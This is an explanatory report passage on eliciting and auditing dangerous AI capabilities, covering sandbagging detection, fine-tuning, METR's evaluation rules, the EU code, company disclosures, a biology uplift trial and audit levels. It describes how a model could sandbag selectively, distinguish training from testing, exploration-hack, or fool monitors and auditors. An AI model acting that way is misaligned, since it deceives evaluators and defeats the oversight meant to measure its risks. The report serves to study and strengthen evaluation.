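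The method fails when a model underperforms only on the tasks that matter most. General training for helpfulness may never include such tasks, in which case it won't correct the underperformance. The developer then has to argue that targeted sandbagging is unlikely.

Redwood Research suggests checking for sandbagging by looking at whether the model can come up with the strategy, whether its scores fall below the trend set by earlier models, and whether it fails easy tasks while passing harder ones. If a model held back on only a few tasks, the low scores would stand out, but if it held back on many, engineers trying to improve it would probably train the behavior away.

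Both signs are weaker when nobody knows what score to expect. An evaluator would notice if a model that programs well failed simple programming tasks, but might not notice a low score on fooling a monitor that reads the model's internal values. Redwood Research also judged that models at the time were not capable of targeted sandbagging. Those models were much weaker than today's, so a developer would need new evidence to apply that judgment to current models.

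### Fine-tuning on the dangerous task

The second method trains the model on examples of the dangerous task and tests it on others. The argument for it needs three assumptions, each of which can be false: the model also holds back on the training examples, holding back lowers its reward or raises its loss there, and training then stops it from holding back.

Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other models, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half. Training would then not affect the sandbagging, and the evaluator would record a low score for collusion.

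Even when the training set includes the right task, the model may be able to tell training from testing. In ordinary fine-tuning it learns from text that people wrote, while in the test it continues its own text. A model that recognises its own writing could imitate the training examples well and still underperform in the test. Redwood Research reports a suggested remedy, in which people replace irregular stretches of the model's answers with their own writing, so that the model can't predict where the next human passage will come.

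The training signal may also be too poor. People can't demonstrate or recognise a performance that is beyond them, and a model's best strategy may differ from a human's. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to work like humans could make them worse.

Training pushes hardest against the habits that lower a model's score the most. If a model held back on one training task in 1,000, correcting this would raise its average score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training would push against it only weakly. However, an attacker may need the model to perform only one dangerous task.

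Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but it is vulnerable to exploration hacking, in which a model never tries the strategies that would earn a high reward. Redwood Research thinks people can often deal with this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does.

Fine-tuning may also teach the model an ability it lacked, which would make the estimate of the danger too high. For an upper bound, that is a more tolerable error than an estimate that is too low.

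Developers can test either method on models with known hidden abilities, as researchers did with password-locked models. Redwood Research considers success on a variety of such tests fairly strong evidence that a method works, if there is also a good theoretical reason to expect it to. But researchers can hide and recover only abilities they already know how to bring out. For example, if a model could learn effectively during a month of use, but nobody could train it to show this ability, then nobody could build a locked model to test for it.

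### METR's rules for failed runs

METR's guidelines give a procedure for finding hidden ability. The evaluator first gives the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, and the best available harness. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason step by step, run commands and see their output, and manage a task too long for its memory. If several versions of the model or harness exist, the evaluator uses the one that scores highest.

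The evaluator then works on a set of practice tasks and sorts the failures by cause.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or the harness cuts off the instructions | Fixes it, even in the final test, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the practice tasks and accepts it in the final test |
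| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treats it as spurious, or fixes it on the practice tasks and accepts what remains |

Under these rules, a refusal never counts as evidence of inability, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove it. The same applies to a false claim that the model can't use the internet, and to a half-finished task with a suggestion that someone else complete it.

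At the end, the evaluators explain every failed run in writing. They also state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong. METR doesn't ask for a guarantee that no such method exists, since another team might try 100 ideas and within a week find one that works.

METR acknowledges that the rules can also produce too high a score if evaluators treat real failures as spurious. If a model passes 30 of 100 tasks and spurious problems stop it on another 40, counting those 40 as successes gives a score of 70%. But if the model would have later failed half of those 40 for a real reason, the correct score is 50%. Fixing the spurious problems and running the tasks again avoids this error but takes more work.

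METR described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet followed it in a full evaluation. The procedure can be hard to finish. In later work with an early version of OpenAI's o1 model, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had. Small changes to the harness were still raising the scores, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

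### The European code

A European Union code for AI companies now includes similar expectations. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's list does not include Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

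Companies that follow the safety chapter must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that reduce the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. At a minimum, testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the relevant misusers, and the test must match the model's expected use, including its harness and tools. These two standards correspond to different rows of the table of claims, so one test will rarely meet both.

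The company also has to compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk when the model's capabilities are fully elicited. For the Fable and Mythos network, this would mean reporting both hacking results side by side. The acceptable level of risk must include a margin for things the evaluators may have missed, but the chapter doesn't specify how large that margin should be.

Some of the requirements are practical. Evaluators should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. According to the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most of the risks it covers, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

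### What companies have reported

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what each of eight companies disclosed about its elicitation for one 2025 model.

| Company and model | Elicitation reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tools and harnesses, flexible token limits, repeated attempts, prompts revised after failures, and helpful-only versions for chemical, biological and nuclear risks |
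| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts on some hacking tests, tools, and helpful-only versions, harnesses and prompting "where relevant" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Harnesses and tools, 10 to 50 attempts on hacking tests, and prompts with several turns |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned |
| xAI, Grok-4 | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

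The last five companies may have done work they didn't report. But Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6 are open-weight models, and for such models only the most demanding test in the table of claims gives much reassurance. Readers can't tell from those companies' documents whether anyone ran that test.

The fuller reports are also incomplete. OpenAI did not specify which of its tests used a helpful-only model, so readers can't tell whether a low score means the model couldn't do the task or refused to.

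The number of attempts allowed matters when comparing companies. A model that solves a hacking task on 10% of independent attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 99.5% chance in 50. Two equally capable models could therefore get quite different scores under OpenAI's and Google's rules.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is clearer on this point because it reports the hacking abilities of the two versions separately. Readers can therefore match each version's results to the people who have access to it.

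### How full-effort tests can mislead

Testing a system with every safeguard off and every tool on can overstate what it does in practice. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games came from a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, and somebody who pastes a puzzle into a chat window shouldn't expect the same performance.

For dangerous abilities, there is also a gap between what a model can do and what a person can do with its help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured this gap in a real laboratory. Leading models were already beating experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so the researchers tested whether the models would help beginners carry out the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

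The study included 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 used the internet without AI. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The models had no safety classifiers, so participants faced fewer restrictions than an ordinary customer might.

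The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them, and the difference was not significant. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where the success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it, but this difference fell just short of significance (*P* = 0.059). It was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions.

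AI seemed to help people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

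The logs suggest why high test scores didn't lead to finished experiments. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows more clearly than text how to handle cells.

Some of the models' ability may therefore have stayed latent because the participants, who had four hours of general training in using AI, didn't know how to elicit it. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so extra use alone doesn't seem to have been enough.

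The same caution applies to the trial, which found no significant difference on its main measure. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If someone had thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or had no effect, the lack of a significant difference alone should lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%.

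Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Later models are better, and someone misusing a model might have more expertise or tools designed for biology. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain their own materials, which would be a serious obstacle for most people. The trial is evidence of what beginners could do with mid-2025 models in eight weeks. A test in which experts used a fine-tuned model would be evidence about a different group, and a regulator would need to know about both.

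### What auditors can see, and what it costs

Outside auditors can confirm a claim only if they have access to the surface it concerns. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance so that readers know how much an audit could have found.

| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with classifiers on or off | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
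| 2 | Months | Model internals, sample logs, staff interviews and the right to remove all safeguards | Problems in systems they didn't sample, and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models and their weights, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Checks on hardware and records that nobody can secretly alter | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

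Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top two levels were not yet practical when they wrote in January 2026.

A first-level audit can support a statement that auditors found no evidence of some ability in three weeks of testing through the API. The statement specifies the surface and the amount of testing, so readers should not mistake it for a claim about what the model could do after fine-tuning. At the second level, auditors would also check that the model they tested is the one the public uses. Wang and colleagues could not confirm this when they compared chat products with the API.

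Auditors who assess one product correctly can also draw the wrong conclusion about the company, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". A favourable audit of the main chat product doesn't cover other systems the company may have, such as preview versions for partners, models fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than anything it sells.

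Giving auditors deeper access creates risks. Somebody could steal weights or commercial secrets through an auditor, and a helpful-only model is dangerous if someone misuses it. Auditors can reduce these risks by working on the company's premises or on monitored computers. Companies preparing a merger similarly let a separate team examine confidential records.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a company sees the questions, it can train its next model on them, and later scores will be a poor measure of that model's general ability. Software that hides the model from the auditor and the questions from the company would help both sides. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

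### When the product changes

An evaluation can go out of date without any change to the network. The company may add a tool, relax a filter or send requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and want every audit to list the settings its conclusions depend on. A significant change to those settings would suspend the conclusions until somebody reviewed them.

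The European code similarly requires a company to update its report on a model if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Possible reasons include new tools, further training and a larger computing budget for each answer. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change to users. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months anyway.

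Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Ten tools that customers can switch on or off allow 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations, more than anyone is likely to pay to audit. Testing only the combination with every tool switched on is cheaper, but a model may do worse when it has too many tools to choose from, so the test could miss capabilities the model has with fewer tools.

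A table of claims can help a company decide which tests to repeat after a product changes. If the company adds a web browser to its chat product, it has to repeat its tests of the old version, because they no longer describe the product people use. But the upper bound from an earlier test of the helpful-only model still holds if that test included an equally good browser. A demanding test at the start can therefore reduce the amount of retesting later.

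That upper bound also goes out of date as people find better ways to elicit what a model can do. There is no agreed standard for how large an improvement in elicitation should trigger a new evaluation.
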